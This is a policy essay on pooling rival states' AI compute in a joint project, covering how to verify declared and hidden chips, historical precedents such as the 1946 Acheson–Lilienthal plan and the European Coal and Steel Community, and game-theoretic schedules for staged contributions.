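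Members could use the finished models over the internet without holding the weights. Eurodif's partners could similarly buy enriched uranium but had no access to the technology. Harack and colleagues note that whoever controls the data centre can cut off access, so a state may not want to build important services on it. The project would also have to prove that it was running the promised model and not a weaker one. Members could still train their own models on the answers, unless the project limited how many questions they asked or watched for suspicious patterns. Governments would dislike having the project's staff read their questions.

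If researchers had to wait before joining a national programme, their knowledge would be less valuable when they joined. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a researcher who waits a year brings home methods that need about 2.8 times as much compute as the project's latest ones. The wait would put little burden on the project, but it relies on researchers being honest enough not to share what they know during that year.

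The project could avoid creating many secrets by using published methods and growing through more compute. A member's staff would then learn little that was new, and they could not take the added compute home as knowledge. But national programmes could keep improving their methods and catch up. At the eight-month rate, each chip at home would become about 2.8 times as useful in a year, so the pool would have to grow 2.8-fold to keep its lead. The world's compute has recently grown a little more slowly than that. In the example, the pool could keep its lead if it received every new chip that A and B bought, which would take it from 7.8 million H100-equivalents to about 27.6 million in the first year. It would fall behind if the states kept the new chips.

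The joint project could also give its researchers work that is safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues think that common protocols and methods for verifying AI agreements may be especially suitable for joint research by rivals. They cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

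If states sent their best AI researchers to work on verification, they would slow their national programmes without teaching each other how to build stronger models. The International Science and Technology Center tried something similar with weapons scientists. However, some safety research also makes models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, was partly a safety technique but also made them much more useful. Governments would also be tempted to send their second-best people.

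### When AI does more of the research

These controls all matter less if national programmes can replace the people they send away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current AI R&D acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

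AI already helps individual researchers a great deal. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. If State A sent away 600 of its 1,000 researchers and AI then made the remaining 400 two and a half times as productive, those 400 could do the work of the original 1,000.

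The joint project's researchers would also become more productive, so A's programme would still be smaller by comparison. That changes once AI can replace researchers rather than just assist them. The table applies the model from the start of this section to three invented cases. In each, A starts with 1,000 human researchers and gives up either 60% of them or 60% of its research compute. Giving up the compute also removes 60% of the AI researchers, because they run on chips.

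| Work done by AI at the start | A's slowdown if it pools people | A's slowdown if it pools compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 34% |
| As much as 1,000 people | 18% | 46% |
| As much as 9,000 people | 3% | 57% |

As AI takes over the research, pooling people does almost nothing to slow a national programme, while pooling compute slows it more than before. The exact percentages depend on the model, but the effects move in these directions because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to run.

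How soon this happens is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away. Tadepalli thinks AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, because the company probably also increased the compute it used for experiments. If so, AI has replaced less human work than METR believes, but compute matters more, and Tadepalli favours rules that restrict research compute. Davidson points out that Anthropic sped up this much without running short of compute, which is evidence against the strongest claims that experiments hold research back, although a shortage could still come later.

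Pooling researchers might then be more useful for what each side learns about the other than for the work the researchers stop doing at home. If A's best researchers worked beside B's, B would have a better idea of what A's methods could achieve with a given number of chips, and so of how much to fear a hidden stock of them. B would gain this reassurance only if its researchers could report what they learned, but the rules against leaks would forbid that.

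## Checking what each state keeps outside the pool

Pooling makes it easier to check the chips a state declares it has kept at home, but does little to reveal hidden chips. In the illustrative example, State A and State B each pool 60% of their compute. A keeps 4.0 million H100-equivalents and B keeps 1.2 million. Each wants to be sure the other is not using its remaining chips to train its own frontier model.

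Inspectors then have 60% fewer chips to check, but not necessarily 60% fewer sites. Suppose A starts with 40 large data centres of 200,000 chips each and 400 small ones of 5,000 each. If it hands over the chips from 30 large sites, it meets its quota, but B still has to visit 410 of the 440 sites. If it empties all the small sites and 20 of the large ones, it also meets its quota, and B has only 20 left to visit. A pooling agreement should therefore specify which sites to empty first.

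Inspectors cannot ignore small sites, because a cheating state could spread a large training run across many of them. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites of around 5,000 chips might be big enough for this.

Pooling can also simplify the rule that inspectors enforce. If members reserve all frontier training for the joint project, any frontier training outside it is a breach, and nobody has to decide whether the model was meant for medicine or for war.

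### The "red light" of 1946

This reasoning comes from the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In January 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to study the problem. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants first considered a treaty under which countries would keep their own nuclear plants, promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. They unanimously concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

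The consultants mainly objected that peaceful and military nuclear work follow much of the same path, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with its material. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as check the instruments. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that talented people would want such dreary police work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind and would not recognise a new kind of plant. Each country's suspicion that its rivals were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

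Barnard and colleagues proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could make material for bombs. It alone would research nuclear explosives. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. But a country that opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it planned to do with the ore. They called this a "red light" because other countries could react without waiting for proof of a bomb.

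The Authority would still carry out some inspections. Its geologists would survey countries for uranium, and it might ask an international court for access to a suspicious site. The consultants thought no country could hide a bomb programme big enough to matter, because there were so many difficult steps between the mine and the weapon.

They also wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries. A United Nations guard could offer only token resistance to a host's army, so the real protection would be that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs and would not be at a disadvantage. Spreading facilities out makes a pool safer but harder to monitor. Belfield prefers to keep a joint AI project's computers close together, partly because it would be harder to show that a scattered project had no secret training run.

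### How the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the consultants' plan but added that violators must face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and only then decide how to check compliance. The United States would not give up its bombs before controls were in place, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto.

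A UN commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Baruch's manner had not helped. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that when Gromyko asked for time to think, Baruch gave him three days.

A more patient negotiator would probably have failed too. In August 1945, months before the consultants met, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The plan therefore failed before anyone could test whether its warning signal would work.

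### Why chips are harder than uranium

The 1946 rule was simple because it banned countries from owning certain things. A rule that reserves frontier training for a joint project bans only one use of chips that members may lawfully own. Inspectors would have to work out whether A was using its remaining 4.0 million chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, which is very close to the problem the consultants were trying to avoid.

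States could copy the 1946 rule more closely by banning some kinds of hardware outside the pool, such as all undeclared chips and all large groups of chips with fast connections between them. Inspectors who found either would not need to know what the chips were computing.

The consultants had a similar idea for nuclear fuel. They wanted countries to run their reactors on "denatured" material, which would produce power but be hard to use in a bomb. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Chips with slow connections are a rough equivalent, since they can run a finished model but are poor at training a large one together. But a state that expelled the inspectors could probably install faster connections much sooner than it could purify denatured fuel.

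### Four checks on declared sites

Inspectors would start by counting the chips and confirming how they are connected, as they would in a neutral data centre. Cameras at the exits would then help ensure that nobody removed any chips. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. The states would also have to agree on which chips to count. The best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so exempting them would make inspections easier but leave a loophole.

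States might one day check where a chip is by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply would show that the chip was near the server. This would reveal only the chip's rough location, which military leaders might accept more readily than a visit. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies from somewhere else. The method also needs new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and better protection against tampering than chips have today.

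The second check limits the connections between machines. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. Groups of chips running finished models need to exchange far less data. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to anything outside it. A single group of 128 H100s would need about 620 years to do 10²⁷ calculations, the limit Forethought proposed for training outside its joint project.

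A slow connection would make it hard for groups to work together, as an example with invented figures shows. A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights might take up two trillion bytes. Sending it once at 10 million bits per second would take more than 18 days, while sending a written answer to a user's question would take a fraction of a second.

Scher and Thiergart think this check needs only minor changes to existing equipment and would not require inspectors to see anyone's code. It may become less effective as researchers find ways to train models with less communication. It also would not stop a state from running finished models, including models working as AI researchers on a secret project.

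The third check is to monitor electricity and network traffic. A power meter can show roughly how hard the chips are working, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably detect training that a state was trying to disguise. Power readings are therefore most useful for checking other evidence.

Traffic monitoring can be much more exact. Recording everything the chips send each other would be impractical, so small devices would sit where data enters or leaves each group of chips. For each piece of data, a device would give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data that does not reveal it. If the operator later shows inspectors the data, they can recompute the string and see whether it matches, so the operator cannot substitute more innocuous data. If neither state trusts the other's device, each can install its own and compare the results.

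Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install devices of this general kind after as little as several months of focused work, partly because the devices would not need the most advanced chips. They are less sure how much installing them everywhere would cost or how long it would take.

The fourth check tests samples of the work. The operator logs every job, and inspectors choose some at random, rerun them in a neutral data centre and compare the results with the earlier commitments. They need to rerun only enough jobs to show that the computing hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run.

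Pooling helps most with this check. A run of 10²⁷ calculations would take about 700 million hours of work by a single H100, or 2% of what A's remaining 4.0 million chips could do in a year. Suppose A hid the run behind false log entries and inspectors re-ran 200 random samples of equal size. The chance that at least one sample was false would be

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Before pooling, the same run would have taken 0.8% of A's computing time, and inspectors would have needed about 500 samples for the same chance of catching it. For B, pooling would reduce the number of samples from about 150 to 60.

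This calculation assumes that inspectors always detect a false entry when they rerun it. But today's AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would have to distinguish small accidental differences from fraud. They would also need a neutral data centre that both states trusted with their secrets.

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most verification methods still needed years of research. Engineers have since begun to test some of them. In a post from the second half of 2026, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which monitors network traffic and re-runs work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures.

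These are the developers' own descriptions of unfinished work, and the scale is still tiny. At 72 chips to a rack, A's remaining chips would fill more than 55,000 racks. States could count chips and inspect buildings now, and could probably limit connections fairly soon. They could not yet rely on traffic records or repeated samples to police a ban on frontier training.

### What happens to the hidden share

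All four checks apply only to chips a state has declared. Pooling reduces the number of chips each state keeps openly but does not change the upper limit on what the state might be hiding, so a hidden stock of the same size would be larger relative to what it keeps openly.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Declared at home before pooling | 10.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Declared at home after pooling 60% | 4.0 million | 1.2 million |
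| Possible hidden stock | 0.5 million | 0.45 million |
| Hidden stock as a share of declared chips at home, before | 5% | 15% |
| The same share, after | 12.5% | 37.5% |

If a state pools a fraction p of its chips, and its rival's estimate of its total is off by a fraction e, the state could be hiding up to e / (1 − p) times as many chips as it declares outside the pool. This ratio rises faster as p increases. If both states pooled 90%, A could be hiding half as many chips as it declared at home, and B one and a half times as many.

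This gives A reason to feel less safe. Before pooling, A's lead over B appeared to be 3.3 to 1 and was at least 2.9 to 1. After pooling, A's lead outside the pool still appears to be 3.3 to 1, but it is only 2.4 to 1 if B has hidden 450,000 chips. Keeping the hidden share at its original level would require B to estimate A's total to within 2% instead of 5%, and A to estimate B's to within 6% instead of 15%.

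Pooling can help with this indirectly, because inspectors who no longer have to visit the pooled chips' old sites can spend more time checking factory records and investigating suspicious buildings. A large undeclared group of chips is a breach whatever it is computing, so the red light works here as the consultants intended, though someone still has to find the chips.

### The most secret chips stay at home

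States would also choose which chips to give up, and they would probably keep the ones used for military and intelligence work. Suppose a tenth of A's original chips, or 1.0 million, do secret work. If A keeps all of these out of the pool, their share of the chips inspectors have to check rises from a tenth to a quarter. B would have fewer chips to inspect, but A would be much less willing to give inspectors access to them.

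States that could choose what to give an AI pool would probably keep the most dangerous work and contribute the safer work. The 1946 plan would have avoided this by having the international authority take over the most dangerous work and leave the safer work to individual countries.

Harack and colleagues suggest putting secret chips in sealed shipping containers. Both states would inspect the hardware at a joint facility, install sensors and close the container. Its owner could then move it anywhere without telling the other side. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it or used its chips to break the rules. The owner would route these messages through its own network to disguise where they came from. If a container sent no messages for longer than an agreed time, its owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

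The sensors might still give away the containers' locations. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note exactly when each container registered it. After doing this in a few different places, the rival could work out where the containers were. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Even if the sensors revealed nothing, satellites might spot the containers' power supply. A container holding 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts with its cooling, and A's million secret chips would fill 1,000 containers.

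Repairs would be awkward because replacing a broken chip would require returning the container for inspection. Owners could include spare chips to cover some failures, but hardware in a container that moved often might break down more than hardware in a building.

The hardest problem is that armies may refuse to let anyone check their computing in detail, even through sealed equipment. Harack and colleagues suggest that rough totals might still give some reassurance. States could also agree to use containers only for running finished models and to do all their training at large sites with known locations. A state that began to break the agreement would then put its training sites at risk of attack, but its rival would know that some of that state's mobile chips would probably survive. Both sides would therefore be less tempted to strike first.

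Harack and colleagues say containerised data centres are highly speculative and need much more research. Even if they worked, they would help only with secret chips that a state was willing to declare, because a government that wanted to hide a project completely would not bring its chips to the joint facility.

### When a small secret project is still dangerous

Belfield argues that the more states invest in a joint project, the less likely it is that one of them is hiding another project of similar size. Belfield has in mind a project run by the United States and its allies, who would use this argument to reassure outside countries such as China. That limits the argument's value, because China might worry more about the large joint project than about a hidden second one.

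The argument is stronger when the rivals are members. In the example, the pool holds 7.8 million H100-equivalents, about 16 times as many as A could be hiding and 17 times as many as B could. A training run that took the whole pool a month would take A's hidden chips almost 16 months. This gap is reassuring if the danger comes from one state pulling ahead. A weaker secret model may be little threat if the members have much better ones and can use them for defence.

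A large lead helps less if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. A model that could design a biological weapon would be dangerous even if the joint project had a far better one. The pool's lead would then mainly delay the danger. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, in about 32 months A's 500,000 hidden chips could do what takes the whole pool today. If the compute needed halves every four months, that would take only about 16 months. This assumes that A has the best methods, which its researchers might have brought home from the joint project.

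The lead would also shrink if the joint project used most of its chips to serve its members or paused training for safety reasons. Belfield acknowledges that the case for such a project would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers got better at training models across scattered sites. Both changes would help a small hidden project more than a large visible one, which already has plenty of chips in one place.

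Comparing the pool only with hidden chips also assumes that inspectors can stop members from misusing their declared chips. If A stopped cooperating and used everything it had outside the pool, it would have up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the pool's advantage would fall from 16:1 to 1.7:1. Against B, which could have up to 1.65 million, the advantage would be 4.7:1.

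## Enlarging the pool in stages

States that distrust each other would probably fill a pool in stages, because a state that hands over a lot at once is badly exposed if its rival doesn't follow. In the illustrative example, the proportional rule asks State A and State B each to give 60% of their chips. If only A delivered, giving up 6.0 million chips, its lead at home would fall from 3.3:1 to 1.3:1. If only B delivered, A's lead would grow to 8.3:1. With a first step of 5%, A's lead would be 3.2:1 if only A delivered and 3.5:1 if only B did, and both sides could tolerate either outcome.

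Harack and colleagues therefore propose that members raise the share of their compute on neutral ground gradually, each adding to the pool only as the other does. They note that states negotiating arms control and factions negotiating an end to a civil war particularly fear sudden shifts in power against them. Many such deals have succeeded or failed while the parties were carrying them out. But Harack and colleagues leave open how to divide an AI agreement into steps, and suggest no sizes, dates or conditions for those steps.

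### Belfield's five phases

Belfield offers something closer to a timetable, though for a project run by the United States and its allies, without China. It has five phases:

1. The members agree on a pilot project, including its funding, location and corporate partners. Companies will already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the project commits to buying the next one.
2. The project builds a data centre and trains a frontier model, with careful risk assessments and tests throughout.
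3. If the pilot goes well, the project buys the following generation of chips and trains a bigger model. The members decide whether to go on each time, roughly every one to two years.
4. Private and national projects join. Governments don't ban them from working alone, but chipmakers sell their most advanced chips to the joint project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. The project later passes its older chips on to licensed companies and agencies in member countries.
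5. The project reaches agreements with adversaries and becomes the main place where they can inspect frontier AI.

The model for enlarging the pool in stages is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its members made a separate decision on whether to fund each new, larger particle accelerator, which let them learn from one machine before paying for the next.

China would be reassured last. A pilot and two larger rounds, at one to two years each, would take three to six years, and the allies would be building some of the world's most powerful AI throughout. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances so rarely provoke a preventive war even though they can shift the balance of power. In their model, the allies avert war by making concessions to their common enemy, and such bargains are possible only if something limits the alliance's power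 or how fast it forms. By this reasoning, Belfield's project should offer China something well before the fifth phase.

Belfield rejects a pool that includes both rivals. Such a pool would have to start roughly where this timetable ends, but without the trust that allies start with.

### Why small instalments can hold

A simple example shows how instalments could replace trust. Suppose states A and B each hand over one instalment a year. Each state loses 1 by giving an instalment and gains 1.5 by receiving one, because it becomes safer, so each has a net gain of 0.5 a year. Each also values next year's gains and losses at 0.9 of this year's.

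If B withholds an instalment, it saves 1. A then stops giving, and B loses its gain of 0.5 in every later year. That lost future is worth

0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 4.5

so withholding doesn't pay. Now suppose the states try to hurry by making a single instalment ten times as large. Withholding it saves 10, while the instalments that follow are still worth only 4.5, so B keeps its chips. Large instalments aren't a problem in themselves. If every instalment were ten times as large, the future would be worth 45 and the deal would hold. The trouble comes when one instalment is large compared with everything still to come.

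For the same reason, the scheme fails if both states know which instalment is last. Nothing follows that instalment, so neither state loses anything by withholding it. Because both can foresee this, neither loses anything by withholding the instalment before it either, and so on back to the first. Real governments may not reason that far ahead, but they would certainly notice the incentive to withhold as the final transfer approached.

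An uncertain ending does less damage. If the scheme has a 10% chance each year of collapsing for some outside reason, next year counts for 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the future is worth about 2.1, still more than the 1 a state saves by withholding. The deal fails once the yearly chance of collapse passes about 26%. This is a worry with AI, because on these numbers a government would have no reason to contribute the next instalment if it saw a higher chance than that each year of somebody building AI so powerful that the agreement stopped mattering.

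Growing chip production helps because each instalment is followed by a larger one, with no foreseeable last transfer as long as factories keep producing. Suppose the pool takes a fixed share of each year's new chips, and output grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently. Next year's gain alone is then worth 0.5 × 2.5 × 0.9, or about 1.1, which exceeds the 1 saved by withholding this year.

A missed instalment is also easy to detect, since the other side counts the chips as they arrive. But A could deliver every instalment on time and still have half a million chips hidden. B's threat to stop its own deliveries deters A from hiding chips only if B has a reasonable chance of finding them.

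### When contributions cannot be taken back

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. They find that this restriction helps cooperation because neither player can cheat by taking back what it has already given, but also hurts it because the only way to punish a cheat is to stop giving more.

This is awkward for a pool meant to keep states from easily recovering their chips, because the threat of withdrawal that supports the agreement weakens as leaving gets harder.

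The players can still cooperate, but only gradually. If they contribute towards a fixed total, and benefits rise in proportion to what they have given, the fastest schedule that gives neither a reason to stop depends on the ratio

1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

With the same numbers as before, the first instalment is about 26% of the total, and each later one is 74% of the one before. If A's total is 6.0 million chips, it gives about 1.56 million in the first year, 1.15 million in the second and 0.85 million in the third. It has given 78% of the total after five instalments and 95% after ten, but it never reaches the full amount. At each instalment, what a state would save by withholding equals the future benefits it would lose, so a larger instalment would give it a reason to withhold. If the states valued next year's benefits at less than two thirds of this year's, they would give nothing.

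The model treats the two players as identical, but A and B differ, so the percentages are only a rough guide. It also assumes that each player knows exactly what the other wants. States that don't know this have reason to start with much less than 26%.

More frequent instalments enlarge the pool much faster. If the states contributed every three months, the first instalment could be 32% of the total, and they could hand over 78% within a year instead of 26%. A state that cheated would have only three months of one-sided gains before the other side responded.

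Contributions may also become harder to make, because a state gives up its least sensitive chips first. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples of this kind, cooperation levels off below the point that would be best for both players, at 90% of it if they value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's. A pool could similarly stall before it includes the chips that worry rivals most.

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, are more pessimistic. In their game, two partners take turns making contributions they can't recover, and some projects that would benefit both never get finished. The partners do much better in a "subscription game", where they make pledges and pay only if the pledges cover the whole cost. Lockwood and Thomas point out that the bad result may also disappear if the partners contribute at the same time, which is an argument for lockstep.

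In a subscription for chips, each state might send its instalment to a holding site, and the pool would take control only when both had arrived. If one failed to arrive, the site would return the other. This would protect a state from a rival that never matches its contribution, but not from one that matches it today and stops next year.

A better solution might be to let states take back a little of what they contribute. Lockwood and Thomas report that a little reversibility makes cheating more profitable but also makes punishment harsher, and that the second effect outweighs the first. The players can then sustain more cooperation than if everything were permanent.

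The threat matters most late in the process. Once A has delivered 95% of its 6.0 million chips, it has only 300,000 left, and withholding them would be a weak response if B turns out to have hidden 450,000. A could demand the right to withdraw, say, 5% of its chips still in the pool each quarter after a proven violation. At that rate it would need more than three years to recover half of them, so B would have plenty of warning. The pool could also keep the chips where they are and cut off a cheating member's computing time, its access to new models, or both. This would be quick to impose and reverse, but the members would need to agree beforehand on who could order it.

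### Coal, steel and a European army

Western European countries tried pooling on two very different scales in the 1950s. After the Second World War, France expected Germany to become the stronger power again and first tried to hold it back. A French plan of 1946 would have limited German steel production and sent an extra 20 million tons of German coal to France each year. The United States blocked the plan in 1947 by insisting that German output rise.

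On 9 May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. He wanted to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". In a letter to the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, he explained that any rearmament would show up first as increased production of coal, iron and steel. The pool would therefore give France early warning as well as some control. This is about the closest precedent in the history of pooling for the argument that a joint project can make rivals easier to check.

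In April 1951, France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). Companies kept their mines and mills, but a new High Authority supervised the market. It could break up cartels, lend money for investment and demand information from companies. According to *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, ECSC Treaty*, a summary of the treaty, the Authority could also check the information companies gave it. It could fine companies that did not comply up to 1% of their annual turnover, and charge them 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay.

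The Authority began by collecting information. The *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions* required it to start using its powers to do so as soon as it took office, and required governments to report any action likely to change the conditions of competition. An AI pool could likewise give its inspectors access to company records before any chips moved.

*European Integration as a Solution to War* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, 2005) argues that the Community was meant to solve a problem of commitment. Germany could promise while it was weak never to threaten its neighbours, but it might have no reason to keep the promise once it grew strong. Knowing this, the neighbours might prefer to fight while they were still stronger. Germany could reassure them by joining an institution that would be damaging to leave.

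They describe three ways an institution can do this. It can produce benefits that end if a member leaves, impose a loss on anyone who leaves, or keep the rising state from pulling too far ahead in strategic goods. They see the Coal and Steel Community mainly as an attempt at the third. It also gave France, Germany and Italy equal voting weight, which the three kept as Germany's economy grew.

The evidence about motives is fairly strong. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier draw on private letters and diaries as well as speeches. They show that industrial groups in Germany, France, Italy and Belgium overwhelmingly opposed the plan, which makes a purely commercial explanation less likely. The evidence that the Community restrained Germany is much weaker. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier concede that it did less to balance industrial growth than its founders hoped. Derek Bok, who assessed its first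 three years in 1955, thought the rapid expansion and mergers in German steel would alarm anyone who had hoped to contain it.

Germany's mills also stayed in Germany, so it could have left the Community and kept them all. The American security guarantee probably did more than the Community to keep the peace. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier reply that few people in the early 1950s foresaw how long the guarantee would last. That helps explain why leaders wanted the Community, but it doesn't show whether the Community would have worked without the guarantee. The United States and China have no stronger common ally to provide one.

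The second attempt went much further. In September 1950, the United States asked for ten German divisions to join NATO's defence of Europe. France was alarmed, and in October its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European Defence Community that would merge the members' troops under a single command. The coal and steel treaty was still six months from signature, so even the smaller pool had not yet started operating.

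The Defence Community would have had its own budget and defence minister, and would have mixed national contingents in the same units. A member that left would have had to rebuild an independent army, which would have made leaving far harder than leaving the coal and steel pool. Members would also have given up their veto for 50 years. All six foreign ministers signed the treaty and four parliaments approved it, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954. Opponents argued that even these terms did not protect France well enough against a rearmed Germany.

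Germany joined NATO with a national army instead of contributing troops to a pooled one. Its allies limited the number of German troops, and raising the limit required the unanimous approval of the council of the Western European Union, a defence organisation that now included Germany.

The Defence Community looks a lot like the oversized instalment in the arithmetic above, since France would have had to give up control of its own army to gain some control over Germany's. But size may not fully explain why the plan fell through, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier also blame France's failure to win American and British support for the version it wanted. Two cases are too few to show how much size mattered.

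France was more careful with its next proposal, Euratom. It wanted a European authority to control nuclear materials, while its own weapons programme stayed under national control. An AI pool might survive its early stages more easily if it initially excluded military chips, even though rivals fear those chips most.

### A schedule for States A and B

The illustrative schedule below raises each state's pooled share from 5% to 60% and sets conditions for each step. The middle columns show how accurate each side's estimate must be to keep the possible hidden stock at no more than 5% of A's declared chips at home and 15% of B's, the same percentages as at the start.

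| Share pooled | B knows A's total to within | A knows B's total to within | What inspectors confirm before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 14% | Both sides have counted the declared chips, agreed how to compare different models and inspected the first neutral data centre |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | The pilot's chips are all in place, and deliveries match factory records |
| 40% | 3% | 9% | Neither side has refused a short-notice visit, and the sites emptied so far are still empty |
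| 60% | 2% | 6% | Checks on computing work at the remaining sites, and several countries host the pool |

The states might never meet the last condition, because nobody can yet verify computing on that scale. In that case the pool could stay at 40%.

Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to make the early steps easier, including cryptographic escrow. Each state lists where its chips are and gives the other a cryptographic commitment to the list, similar to the commitments inspectors would use to monitor network traffic. If B later discovers one of A's data centres, it can ask A to prove that the site was on the original list.

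The list could be false from the start, so inspectors need to open some entries at random. Suppose A lists 440 sites and lies about the number of chips at 20 of them. If inspectors opened 40 entries and visited those sites, they would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one lie. The delay before a state has to reveal an entry could also start long and shorten as trust grew.

Harack and colleagues also suggest exempting a limited number of sensitive sites at first and reducing the number later. A rival could learn something about how much secret work a state does even from the number of exemptions it requests. Inspectors from a third country could make the first visits, and the rivals' own inspectors could take over later.

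Events such as a missed delivery, a broken seal, a refused inspection, an unexplained gap in the factory records, or the discovery of undeclared chips should halt the next step. Any further response should depend on the event. Shipments run late and sensors fail, so a rule that ended the scheme at the first alarm would sooner or later end it by mistake. If one state's delivery was late, the other could hold back the same share until it arrived. A large hidden stock would justify stopping every delivery and cutting off the offending state's computing time until it handed over the chips.

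The members would also have to revise the rules at each stage. Companies would probably look for gaps in them and might make chips that fell just below the threshold for counting, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fit US export rules.

### Can the stages keep pace with AI?

At Belfield's pace of one to two years a step, this schedule would take four to eight years, which is very slow for AI. If the world's compute keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow more than sixfold in two years. If better methods also halve the compute needed every eight months, each chip will do eight times as much work by then, and the combined increase will be about fiftyfold. A pilot with 500,000 of A's chips would shrink from 5% of A's total compute to less than 1% before the members had decided on the second step.

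So the agreement should set each step as a share of the chips a state holds at the time, rather than as a fixed number. States could then contribute mostly new chips. After two years of growth at this rate, A would have about 63 million H100-equivalents. It could pool 60% of them, or 38 million, without giving up any of the 10 million it started with.

Deliveries every three months would suit both the theory and the technology. Inspectors could check seals, deliveries and factory records each quarter, and the members could save larger questions, such as adding a host country, for a yearly review. If all went well, four quarterly steps could take the pool from zero to 60% in a year.

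Construction would probably be slower than that. With 60% of both states' chips after two years, the pool would hold about 50 million H100-equivalents. Even with the efficient chips on sale today, it would need about 40 gigawatts, roughly six times Switzerland's average electricity use. Companies would need that much power anyway, but they would not normally look for it in neutral countries. The states would have to start building there well before they knew whether the pilot had worked, or let the pool fall behind while they waited.

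## Whether rivals would join, and whether monitoring alone would do

A schedule for filling the pool is useful only if both rivals want a joint project. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States and China have so far agreed to talk, but that mistrust remains an obstacle. Researchers disagree about whether the two countries could ever develop AI together, and some would prefer that each keep its own chips and let the other monitor them.

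### The case for a joint American and Chinese lab

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Lawfare, 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that the United States and China should found a lab together. They start from the danger that a state falling behind in the AI race will attack while it still can. They think disarmament would sacrifice too much, because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it might have produced, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools.

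Their solution relies on software costing almost nothing to copy. If the leader shared its best model, the follower would catch up at once. But neither side would believe the other's promise to share, because each could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a top American lab and a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best lab in the world. As long as it stayed the best, each country would know that its rival had nothing better.

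Both governments would put their AI investments into the lab, which could then build up the world's largest stock of compute. Goldstein and Salib don't say how much this would cost. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one suited to American politics and values and the other to Chinese ones. The two countries would split the compute for running models roughly equally, because a state with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies of the model.

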